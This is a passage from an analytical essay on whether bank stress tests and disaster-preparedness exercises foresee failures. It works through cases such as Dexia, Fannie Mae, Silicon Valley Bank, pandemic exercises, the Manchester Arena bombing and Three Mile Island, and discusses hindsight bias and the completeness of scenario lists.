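before falling to the pass mark. Only eight of the 90 banks did better, according to FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test*.

The test took place during a government debt crisis, but no government defaulted in the scenario. City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt* reported that Andrea Enria, the authority's chairman, conceded that supervisors had failed to reassure markets, mainly because of how they had treated government debt. Whether this counts as a wrong scenario or a missing channel of loss, the calculation left out what investors feared most. Capital was also only part of Dexia's problem, because the bank relied heavily on short-term borrowing that lenders could refuse to renew.

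Banco Popular of Spain at most partly fits the description of a bank that passed a stress test and then failed. Supervisors set no pass mark in 2016, although The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland among worst performers in stress tests* gives a capital ratio of 5.5% as the level that markets and regulators would typically expect. Popular's 6.6% was above that, but the European Central Bank says it was the worst result in Spain and the third worst in the whole test. The central bank had taken the result into account when it set Popular's capital requirement. In June 2017 it declared Popular failing because the bank would soon have been unable to pay its debts. It said it did not have enough evidence to declare the bank failing on the basis of capital.

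Runs and shortages of capital can be hard to separate. Popular had many bad loans and had set aside little money against them, so depositors had reason to doubt its capital. A run can also create the shortage that depositors fear. If the bank in the earlier example had to sell €15 billion of bonds quickly at a 10% discount, it would lose €1.5 billion and fall below its pass mark. In testimony to the US Congress, Feldberg (2024) recommended that supervisors test how a bank's funding and solvency affect each other.

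### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee American home loans, and by June 2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of them. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), spent almost a decade developing a stress test for the two companies and brought it into force in 2002. In a paper Fannie Mae published that year, three prominent economists concluded that the companies' risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they met the standard.

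Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac reported more capital than the stress test required in all 24 quarters in which it applied. The government took control of them 68 days after the last of those quarters ended and eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. They found that the test's scenario was mild. OFHEO assumed that house prices would fall 11% from their peak, but in the crash they fell almost 18%. OFHEO also assumed that prices would rise 2% over the first ten quarters, when new mortgages are increasingly likely to default.

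The second fault was an old model. OFHEO used loans made between 1979 and 1997 to estimate how likely borrowers were to default, and never updated the estimates. In data from before 2000, a borrower whose loan covered over 90% of the home's value was about four times as likely to default as one whose loan covered less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, the same borrower was 16 times as likely to default.

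Frame and colleagues then reran the test with corrections, to see when it would have shown that the companies needed more than the legal minimum of capital for these mortgages:

| | OFHEO's house prices | House prices as they really fell |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original model | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated model with extra variables | Near the end of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

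Correcting both faults would have given two years' warning, while correcting either one alone would have given less than a year. The extra variables included borrowers' credit scores and local unemployment.

The scenario is easier to excuse than the model. A national fall in house prices of that size had no precedent in the records, and Frame and colleagues argue that a scenario is not flawed merely because it proves too mild, since holding enough capital for every catastrophe could cost more than it is worth. They do blame OFHEO for including the ten quarters of rising prices in the scenario. OFHEO could have updated the model without any foresight, using data that the companies were already collecting.

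OFHEO also tested only the mortgages that the companies already held, which left out losses on future loans. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Even with both corrections, the calculation implies that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had advised against including future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative. But leaving them out meant assuming that there would be none, which was certainly wrong.

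Some of the data was also wrong. In 2005 OFHEO made Fannie Mae correct its accounts. After the correction, its 2003 capital was almost exactly what the test required, not comfortably above it as Fannie Mae had reported.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served American technology companies, closed on 10 March 2023. It had never taken the supervisory stress test, so it was not strictly a false pass. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, SVB became large enough for the test in June 2021, but because the rules allowed a long transition, its first would have been in 2024.

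Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. Such bonds lose value when rates rise. For example, a ten-year bond bought for $100 that pays 1.5% a year is worth only about $80 once new bonds pay 4%.

The Federal Reserve's adverse scenario for 2022 had interest rates falling, but they rose that year. Mises Wire, published by a free-market institute, reports that the scenario put the ten-year government bond yield at 0.7% by the third quarter, so SVB's bonds would have gained value. In the baseline scenario, meant to describe ordinary conditions, the yield rose to 2.5%, which would have hurt SVB more. The Federal Reserve published the scenarios a few weeks before it started raising rates. CU Times' *Fed's Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023) explains that the Federal Reserve's tests have almost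 always combined a recession with falling rates, with exceptions in 2013 and 2015.

Even a scenario with rising interest rates might not have revealed the problem, because SVB did not have to subtract unrealised losses (falls in the value of bonds it had not yet sold) from its regulatory capital. The rules in force before 2019 would have required it to do so for some of its bonds, which would have lowered its capital at the end of 2022 by $1.9 billion.

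Depositors withdrew over $40 billion from SVB on 9 March, and managers expected to lose more than $100 billion the next day, which together made up about 85% of all deposits. SVB had not taken the 2022 stress test, but its main capital ratio had been 14.9%, slightly above the average for the banks that did. It would very probably have passed, so the long transition period mattered less than the choice of scenario.

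A different kind of stress test did expose SVB's weakness. From July 2022 the bank had to test whether it would have enough cash if depositors withdrew their money, and it repeatedly failed. Managers began to arrange more funding but did not finish, and they switched to less conservative assumptions, which made the results look better. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational". The Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026) reports that an independent review in September 2026 found that supervisory staff knew, or should have known, about the bank's main vulnerabilities. The ABA Banking Journal adds that the reviewers rejected the Federal Reserve's earlier finding that looser rules for mid-sized banks had contributed to the supervisory delays.

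### Warnings that prevent the failures they describe

Defenders of stress tests can answer that a test is not meant to predict which banks will fail. The National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* stated in 2011 that the test was "not a forecast" of either bank's profits. Supervisors use the results to make weak banks raise capital, and a bank that raises it may survive because of the warning.

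This did not help in Dexia's case, because supervisors found no shortfall and so had no reason to ask for more capital. But it is important for judging stress tests in general, and the best evidence for it comes from the American test of 2009. During the financial crisis, supervisors tested the 19 largest banking groups and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. Nine raised their share without new money from the Treasury. Frame and colleagues write that observers widely considered the test credible and thought it had reduced uncertainty about the banks. They attribute this to the Treasury's promise of capital to any bank that could not raise it from investors. None of the 19 failed in the years that followed, but because they had government backing, their survival is weak evidence that the supervisors had estimated the losses correctly.

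Agence Europe's *8 banks fail and 16 banks scrape through stress tests* (2011) reports that European banks had also raised an extra €50 billion in capital by the end of April, before supervisors published the results of the 2011 test. New capital raised the final ratio of Marfin Popular of Cyprus from 3.6% to 5.3%, which turned a fail into a pass. The bank collapsed in March 2013 after heavy losses in Greece.

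If a bank fails a stress test, raises more capital and survives, its survival does not show whether the warning saved it or it was never in danger. But banks that pass and then collapse make headlines. A list of them therefore makes stress tests look worse than they are, and it cannot give an error rate without a count of all the banks that passed.

One way to tell a prevented failure from a false alarm is to subtract the new capital afterwards. If the bank goes on to lose €7 billion, it ends with

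6 + 4 − 7 = €3 billion,

and without the new capital it would have ended €1 billion short. That is good evidence of a prevented failure, provided that the losses would have been the same. If the bank loses only €1 billion, the alarm may have been false, or the recession in the scenario may simply not have happened. A boom cannot refute a warning about a recession.

Another way to judge whether raising capital helps is to compare banks just below the pass mark, which have to raise it, with banks just above, which do not. Banks at 4.9% and 5.1% should otherwise be nearly alike, so if those just above the mark fail more often, the extra capital probably protected the others. This comparison needs many banks and several failures, but in 2011 only eight banks were below 5% and 16 were between 5% and 6%.

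The most practical way to check a stress test is to compare the defaults its model predicts with those that occur, which can be done before any bank fails. Frame and colleagues did this with OFHEO's original model, using the real house prices and interest rates. At the end of 2007, the model predicted that about 0.5% of the mortgages would default within two years, but about 2% did. It also predicted too few defaults in the years before the crash, though by a smaller margin. OFHEO could have run much the same comparison every quarter and learned that the model was wrong while the companies were still solvent.

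### Publishing the test in advance

By law, anyone with the right data had to be able to reproduce OFHEO's test, so the agency published every equation and parameter. Frame and colleagues believe this made the model cumbersome to change and turned the test into a "compliance exercise". The companies could take on risks that they knew the model captured poorly. OFHEO had other reasons to leave the test alone, because the two companies were powerful lobbyists and the agency depended on Congress for its budget.

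The Federal Reserve has recently moved towards more disclosure. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), it asked in October 2025 for public comment on its models, its scenario design and the 2026 scenarios. Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026) describes the final adverse scenario, in which unemployment reaches 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%. In June, Campbell's *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (2026) reported that the banks' total capital fell by less in this test than in any other since a reform in 2020. The Federal Reserve left their capital requirements unchanged while it finished revising the system.

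On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board approved the new rules by six votes to one. 鲍 explains in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that the Fed will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. Banks with large trading operations will face two versions of a sudden market shock, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. From 2028 each bank's capital requirement will depend on the average of its last two results.

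Averaging the results of the two latest tests makes capital requirements steadier. If a bank's capital ratio falls by 3 points in each of two successive tests and by 5 points in a third, the average fall rises only from 3 points to 4. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut the yearly volatility of requirements by about half. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) objects that this does not make the banks less fragile. In the example, the bank has become much riskier, but only half of the increase counts for a year.

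Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests and therefore the banks. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, thinks the test has become too hollow to set capital requirements. He wants supervisors to use it flexibly instead, to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banking associations reply that public scrutiny makes the test more accurate and helps banks plan.

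The associations have a point about accuracy. Frame and colleagues could analyze OFHEO's model only because it was public. The Federal Reserve can also change its scenario every year, whereas OFHEO had to work within limits that Congress set by law. But predictability is dangerous even when the models are good. A bank that expects every adverse scenario to combine a recession with falling interest rates can load up on long-term bonds, which gain value in the test but lose value when rates rise. SVB held such bonds, though it had not yet faced the test.

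Supervisors could avoid much of this conflict by using a different test for each purpose. Feldberg told Congress that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank run "exploratory" scenarios every other year. In 2024 the British exercises covered several scenarios and included firms other than banks, while the European one simulated a cyber attack. Banks could use the published scenario to plan their capital, and supervisors could look for weaknesses with less familiar ones. A sharp rise in interest rates would have been an obvious choice in February 2022.

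## Counting the exercises that matched no disaster

Counting only the banks that collapsed is unfair to stress tests. Counting only the exercises that matched a disaster usually flatters the planners. After a disaster, people search for an exercise that resembled it, and they often find one. Scientific American called both the timing of Event 201 and its choice of a coronavirus "prescient". Writers who praise an exercise in this way seldom spell out their argument, which is roughly this:

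1. The scenario resembled the disaster that followed.
2. Such a resemblance would have been unlikely if the planners had no foresight.
3. So the planners probably had foresight.

The second premise depends on the total number of comparable exercises (the denominator), including those that no disaster matched, so nobody can check it by studying only the one that matched. A full count would sort every scenario that planners might have rehearsed into four categories.

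| | A matching disaster followed | No matching disaster followed |
|---|---|---|
| Planners rehearsed the scenario | Hit | False alarm |
| Planners did not rehearse it | Miss | Correct silence |

Working backwards from disasters leaves out the exercises that no disaster matched. The cases in the preceding sections have this bias too. Except for some of the banks, each was included because a disaster had already happened, or a near-disaster in the case of Blayais. Such cases can show that officials found a fault and left it in place, as they did after Clarke's Learjet exercise, but they can't be used to estimate how often planners choose the right scenario.

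### Matches by chance

Suppose, purely for illustration, that organisers hold 40 pandemic exercises in the years before an outbreak, and that each has a 5% chance of featuring the right family of viruses. If the organisers choose independently, the chance of at least one match is

1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%.

If planners chose their viruses independently and at random, at least one exercise would therefore probably seem "prescient". In practice, planners copy one another, which lowers the chance of a match. If all 40 exercises used the same virus, that chance would be only 5%.

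Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a match should change an observer's mind. The observer takes the odds that the planners have real insight and multiplies them by a ratio: the probability of the evidence if they have it, divided by its probability if they are guessing. Say that insight would raise each exercise's chance of a match from 5% to 15%. At least one match in 40 would then be almost certain, at 99.8%. An observer who began by giving insight a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25, should move to

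0.25 × 0.998 / 0.871 ≈ 0.29,

which is a probability of 22%. The match has barely changed anything.

After a full count, a single match can even be evidence that the planners lacked insight. If they had insight, about six of their 40 exercises should have matched a disaster. If the observer checks all 40 and finds exactly one match, the same rule reduces the 20% to about 1%.

A match on several specific details is worth much more. Suppose the scenario must also include a faulty laboratory test and a government that sidelines its own health agency, and that each of these has a 1 in 5 chance of appearing in a guesser's script but a 1 in 2 chance in the script of a planner with insight. One exercise then matches on everything with a probability of

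0.05 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 0.2%

for guessers and 3.75% for planners with insight. Over 40 exercises the chances of at least one full match are about 8% and 78%, and finding one should raise the observer's trust from 20% to about 72%. The exercises before COVID-19 did not achieve this. They did anticipate shortages of masks, but a guesser would probably have written those into the script of any severe respiratory pandemic. The observer also has to choose the details before looking, since almost any two pandemics will share a few.

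Other organisers' failed exercises matter when judging an organiser whose exercise matched a disaster, because they affect how likely it was to have insight in the first place. If the organiser held a single exercise and its skill is independent of everyone else's, a match triples the odds of insight and raises the observer's estimate from 20% to 43%, however many others tried. But the best available basis for the initial 20% is the record of similar organisers, and if only one exercise in 40 matched, 20% was far too high.

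### How knowing the outcome changes judgement

The calculation assumes that people can judge afterwards how likely a match was. They tend to overestimate it because an event seems more predictable once it has happened, an effect called hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff began measuring this bias in a 1975 paper, later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

Students at two Israeli universities read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the event had ended. Each group read a different ending, so three of the endings were false. Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had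 won gave it 57%. Six versions of the experiment produced 24 such comparisons. In all 24, students rated an outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Raising a probability estimate after learning the outcome is not always a mistake. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. The first four draws produce two of each color, so blue has a 50% chance on the fifth. If the fifth ball is blue, the urn probably holds more blue than red, and the estimate should rise. The students might likewise have learned something about colonial wars from the ending.

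Fischhoff's second experiment makes that excuse much less convincing. He told 80 students the endings but asked them to answer as if they didn't know them, and they still rated the reported outcomes 9.2 points more likely. In a third experiment, students guessed how others who hadn't known the ending had answered, and the increase was 8.7 points. This task resembles that of a public inquiry, whose members must work out what officials could have seen at the time.

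The students also rated the importance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. In one version, students who believed that the British had won gave a rating of 5.8 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1.

Fischhoff compared this with Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor. In her account, the signals of the coming attack were mixed with a great deal of noise, meaning information that pointed elsewhere or nowhere. She wrote that before the event a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". According to the 9/11 Commission, American officials in late 1941 had excellent intelligence that Japan would attack, but they thought Southeast Asia was the most likely target. The intercepts showing Japanese interest in Hawaii stood out only in retrospect. An exercise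 that resembles a later disaster is such a signal, and the other exercises are noise, as were most of the terrorism warnings that Clarke's colleagues received before September 2001.

Later researchers have mostly confirmed the bias, though they disagree about its size. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a modest average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Effects were smaller for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions. This literature may have its own denominator problem, because 83 of the 95 studies were published and journals tend to prefer positive results.

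Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have given mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* and found an effect of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 Brazilians in *Hindsight Bias* and found no significant difference, with a combined effect of only 0.12. FORRT's replication database, in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists another failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, but it resembles the Brazilian study so closely that the two may be the same project. The bias is probably real, but it would be rash to take ten points off every claim that a disaster was foreseeable.

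It is also unclear whether people can correct for hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, recommend considering other causes that could have produced the outcome, and report that this can reduce the bias. But Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was just as large in studies where researchers tried to reduce it as in other studies. It is safer to keep the outcome from the person judging than to ask them to ignore it.

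### How many exercises there have been

Nobody seems to have a full count even for pandemics. The best partial figures are in *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* (Thornton, Iannotti and colleagues, 2021). In a 2018 World Health Organization survey, 42 of the 104 countries that replied had tested their pandemic influenza plans with an exercise in the previous five years. This is a count of countries, each of which may have held many exercises. In 2006 the American government required every state and community to hold pandemic exercises. Scientific American refers to "dozens" of simulations and evaluations over two decades, which must leave out nearly all the local ones.

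The English health authorities wrote ready-made exercises for local organisations, and one of these, Cold Play, was used more than 50 times in 2005 alone. Someone asking whether planners chose the right virus should count Cold Play once, because the scenario was the same each time, but someone asking whether hospitals learned anything should count every use.

Outsiders also see a biased sample of reports. The *New York Times* published the draft report on Crimson Contagion in March 2020. In May, Scotland's *Daily Record* published a leaked report on Silver Swan, a series of influenza exercises in 2015 with 662 participants. The *Guardian* obtained the Cygnus report the same month. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that publishing the Cygnus report was "not in the national interest", but the government released a version in October. Reporters wanted these documents because a pandemic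 had come. They have much less reason to pursue a secret report on an exercise for something that never happened, so such reports tend to stay unpublished.

Police forces hold even more exercises. *A Litany of Failure*, a commentary on the public inquiry into the 2017 bombing of the Manchester Arena, puts the number of relevant exercises that Greater Manchester Police held in the preceding two years at over 100. One of them, Exercise Sherman, simulated an attack in the very room where the bomb exploded ten months later, as The Independent reported. This sounds uncanny. But if each of 100 exercises had even a 1% chance of using that room, the chance that at least one would do so was

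1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

The 1% is invented, but a large arena is an obvious place to set a terrorist attack.

### A fair test of foresight

To test planners' foresight properly, researchers would need a register of exercises whose entries are fixed before any disaster happens. Organisers would enter every exercise when they planned it, recording its date, hazard, mechanism, scale and the capabilities it required. They could seal the entries for secret scenarios. Hallett's recommendation that British governments publish their exercise reports would provide part of this information, but reports written months later are a poor substitute for entries made in advance.

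The researchers would also fix the matching rules beforehand. They might require the same virus family, a death toll within a factor of three and an outbreak within ten years. The people who decide whether a scenario matches an event should not know which events are real. Researchers could show them descriptions of several outbreaks, only one of which had occurred. This can't work for COVID-19, since they all lived through it, but it could work for a chemical accident or a small epidemic in a distant country.

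Correct silences need a fixed list too, because the number of disasters that nobody rehearsed and that never happened is otherwise endless. Imagine a list of 20 virus families. Planners rehearse six of them, and over the next decade two families cause serious epidemics, both of which the planners had rehearsed. The count is two hits, no misses, four false alarms and 14 correct silences. Six families picked at random would include both with a probability of

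6/20 × 5/19 ≈ 8%.

That is mildly impressive, unless planners could also have found both by following a simple rule, such as rehearsing whatever caused the last few epidemics.

### Judging exercises by the capabilities they build

Many organisers would reject such a test on the grounds that an exercise is not a forecast and can leave people better able to respond even if its scenario never comes true. This is right for most operational exercises, so it is unfair to call one a "false alarm" because no disaster matched it. Wohlstetter similarly concluded from Pearl Harbor that, since nothing will provide certainty, "our plans must work without it". But organisers who dismiss mismatches for this reason cannot also claim credit when a disaster matches their scenario.

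They also take on a demanding standard of evidence, because they have to show that participants could do something new after the exercise, could still do it when an emergency came, and then did better than similar people who had not taken part. Successes may be hard to see, as they are with banks that raise capital after a warning.

So far there is little evidence of this quality. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* notes that the United States has spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002, and that there are many anecdotes of better responses but little systematic data. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, still call the effect of exercises on real emergencies "an underdeveloped area of research". Their search for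 evidence on how to design exercises found 15 studies, ten of which only described and evaluated a single exercise.

Participants tend to be positive about exercises. Countries that had held joint exercises said the exercises improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, according to *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness in Asia, the Middle East and Africa*. The same paper reports that participants rated exercises lowest for identifying key gaps, which matters because finding faults is one of the main reasons to hold them.

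The most informative study concerns the Manchester bombing of 22 May 2017, which killed 22 people. Two months earlier, health staff in the city had taken part in Exercise Elsa, a tabletop exercise, and Exercise Socrates, which simulated a bombing and shooting at Manchester Airport with 187 casualties. In both, they tried out a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. For *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response to a mass casualty terrorist incident* (2020), Skryabina, Betts and colleagues surveyed 86 staff who had responded to terrorist attacks in 2017, nearly all of them in Manchester. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not.

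| Average rating | Exercised | Not exercised |
|---|---|---|
| Own training | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Own response | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Staff who had exercised felt better trained, but they did not rate their own performance or their organisation's much higher. The evidence is self-reported, though Skryabina and colleagues call it "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. Most of the researchers worked for Public Health England, which had helped to test the plan.

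The comparison may also hide a benefit, since the two groups worked side by side that night and some staff said they had relied on colleagues who had been at Socrates. In the interviews, one doctor said the exercise had taught them to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and believed that this saved lives. Hospitals accepted their allotted numbers of patients without waiting for a telephone call, and one interviewee said nobody would have chosen to use the new plan without the confidence gained from Socrates. Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, 24 said it made a difference, compared with five of the 13 who had attended Elsa. This suggests that practising in real time is more useful than discussion, at least when the emergency comes soon afterwards and closely resembles the exercise. The study cannot show whether Socrates would have helped with a flood.

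The police and fire services had rehearsed too, but they performed much worse. In Exercise Winchester Accord, a mock attack on a shopping centre in May 2016, a police inspector refused to let ambulance and fire crews in, which delayed them by 90 minutes. After the real bombing, fire crews took two hours to arrive, as ITV News' *Arena Inquiry* (2021) reported. According to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*, the inquiry's chairman, Sir John Saunders, found that the police officer in charge of the initial response had far too much to do, and that the officer in the same role during Winchester Accord had also been unable to cope. *A Litany of Failure* explains that the organisers missed this problem because they were testing whether the officer could work from headquarters instead of the control room, and did not consider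 that the job might be too much for one person anywhere.

Greater Manchester Police admitted in 2022 that it had not acted on the lessons of earlier exercises. Some of the agencies had no system for making sure that their staff learned from exercises, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Despite over 100 exercises, including one set in the room where the attack later happened, a fault exposed in one exercise a year before the attack remained uncorrected.

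Researchers could get better evidence for more common emergencies. Hospitals or fire stations could hold the same exercise at different times, in random order, and researchers could use logged times instead of opinions to compare those that had already held it with those still waiting. Suppose that crews typically take 60 minutes to bring out the last casualty, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and that an exercise saves 15 minutes. Researchers would then need about 28 emergencies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Large fire services could collect data on that many road accidents fairly quickly, but no city has enough bombings for this kind of comparison.

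## What it means for a set of scenarios to be complete

Counting hits and misses requires a fixed list of possibilities, such as the 20 virus families in the earlier example. If a twenty-first family causes the next epidemic, it can't be counted as either. Planners therefore want to know whether a list is complete, meaning that it includes everything that matters for its purpose. Because purposes differ, "complete" has at least four senses.

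### Four senses of completeness

Suppose a company runs one ferry with up to 100 people aboard. Its safety manager writes three scenarios, all fires in the engine room. In the first, one engineer suffers burns. In the second, ten people die, and in the third, the ship is lost with everyone on it.

| Sense | What a complete list includes | What the ferry list lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Every accident that could happen | Collisions, groundings and most fires |
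| Mechanisms | Every way in which harm could arise | Flooding, capsizing, food poisoning |
| Levels of harm | Every size of loss, up to the largest | Nothing important |
| Capabilities | Everything the crew might have to do | Pumping out a flooded hull, isolating sick passengers |

The list covers every level of harm from one injury to a total loss, but a crew trained on it would not know what to do about a hole in the hull.

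No set of scenarios can be complete in the first sense, because two fires that start a minute apart are different events. Planners therefore have to group events into categories, and which of the other senses they need depends on what they are doing. An insurer deciding how much money to hold mainly needs the levels of harm and their probabilities, while an engineer trying to prevent accidents needs the mechanisms.

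A short list of scenarios may be enough to prepare a ship's crew if it covers the capabilities they need. A fire, a flooded hull and an outbreak of illness could together require nearly everything the crew can do, even if the manager never thought of a collision with a whale. British pandemic planners hoped that an influenza scenario would similarly cover the capabilities needed for other pandemics, but it did not require mass testing, which Covid-19 did.

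### The "everything else" category

Many risk analysts use a definition from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. To state a risk is to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N.

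Kaplan and Garrick did not want analysts to multiply probability by damage and report one number. A certain death and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths both come to one expected death, but they call for different preparations.

The definition makes the list of scenarios part of the risk, so a gap in the list is serious. Critics had already raised this problem with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which estimated the risk of accidents at American power reactors. They objected that a finite analysis cannot cover an infinite list of scenarios, and they worried about the ones nobody had thought of.

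Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and added a category, numbered N + 1, for every scenario not already listed, which made the set "logically complete". Analysts still often add this category, according to TU Delft's textbook *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*.

Adding the category "anything else" makes any list of scenarios exhaustive, because every event either belongs to one of the other categories or does not. For example, "the engine catches fire" and "anything else" is an exhaustive list for a ferry, but the crew cannot rehearse "anything else" or buy equipment for it.

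Kaplan and Garrick thought the category was "a little bit more than a trick", because it forces the analyst to give the unlisted scenarios a probability. There is always some evidence for this, namely that none of them has happened yet. Suppose that reactors have run for 500 years in total without an unlisted accident. If such accidents came once in 100 reactor-years, the chance of this clean record would be

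e^(−500/100) ≈ 0.7%,

whereas at once in 10,000 reactor-years it would be about 95%. The record is strong evidence against frequent surprises and says almost nothing about rare ones.

They also miscount unlisted accidents, setting the number at zero because any that had occurred would now be on the list. If a surprise comes every 100 years and analysts add it to the list each time, the count of unlisted accidents keeps returning to zero and the estimate stays low. A fairer count would include every accident that was missing from the list when it happened. The triplet also needs a figure for damage, which is hard to supply for a scenario that nobody has described.

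### Known and unknown omissions

Nuclear analysts call the doubt that comes from missing scenarios "completeness uncertainty". NRC guidance distinguishes omissions that analysts know about from those they do not. Among the known omissions, a plant's owner may have no model of earthquakes, or of accidents while the reactor is shut down for maintenance. Analysts may also leave something out because they think it negligible, or because there is no agreed way to model it, as with the effects of ageing or poor organisation.

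A known omission can be bounded. Suppose that the listed accidents add up to 2 meltdowns per 100,000 reactor-years, that the regulator's limit is 10, and that the analysts left out fires started by earthquakes. If earthquakes strong enough to start such a fire come 3 times in 100,000 years, the analysts can assume that every one of them causes a meltdown. The total is then at most

2 + 3 = 5 per 100,000 reactor-years,

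which is still under the limit, so they don't need a detailed model of the fires. Nobody can do this for an accident that nobody has thought of. The NRC leaves unknown omissions to other methods, such as safety margins.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The *Reactor Safety Study* was the first of its kind, and even some of its supporters were nervous about it. Stephen Hanauer, an official at the NRC's predecessor, wondered whether they dared attempt it "till we really know how", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The study used event trees to trace a fault forward through everything that might fail next, and fault trees to trace a failure back to its possible causes.

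The NRC then asked seven outside experts to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, thought the method sound but were certain that the study understated its margins of error. They called completeness in a mathematical sense "conceptually impossible". They cared more about whether analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that anything they had left out contributed little to the risk. They counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk. In the three years since the study, nobody had found one that large, though some reviewers had a "nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up.

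In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. On 28 March, a minor fault shut down a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the fuel melted.

The accident combined a disturbance in normal operation, a small coolant leak and human error. The 1975 analysts had named all three as important contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that neither the NRC's researchers nor its regulators were giving these contributors enough priority. The 1975 study therefore did rather well at listing mechanisms, and the larger failure was that the regulator did not act on it.

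The study did less well on detail. The analysts had examined only two reactors closely, neither of them at Three Mile Island, and had applied the results to 98 others without estimating how much uncertainty this added. The reviewers thought the study was too pessimistic in one respect, because it gave operators no credit for improvising, as the staff at Browns Ferry in Alabama had done during a fire in 1975. But at Three Mile Island, poor training and a badly designed control room led the operators to misdiagnose the problem repeatedly, and their intervention made things worse.

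The study had put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. If American reactors had run for 500 years in total by then, the chance of at least one meltdown was

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^500 ≈ 2.5%.

The analysts had allowed for a fivefold error, which raises this to about 12%. A reply from the power industry's research institute, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, had argued that the figures understated the risk by less than a factor of four at worst, and most likely overstated it. One accident cannot refute that, but it makes it harder to believe that the figures overstated the risk.

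### The car that would not start

Somebody has to judge how much belongs in "everything else", and people seem to judge it badly. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1978. They showed students a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups each saw a tree with three of those six branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch they saw.

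If students had noticed what was missing, they would have moved its share to "all other problems". Those who saw the full tree gave the starting system 19.5%, ignition 14.4%, mischief 5.1% and other problems 7.8%. With the first three removed, "other" should therefore have risen to

19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 + 7.8 = 46.8%.

It rose to 14%. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

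| Group | People | "Other" should be | "Other" was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | – | 7.8% |
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief | 29 | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 26 | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | – | 6.0% |
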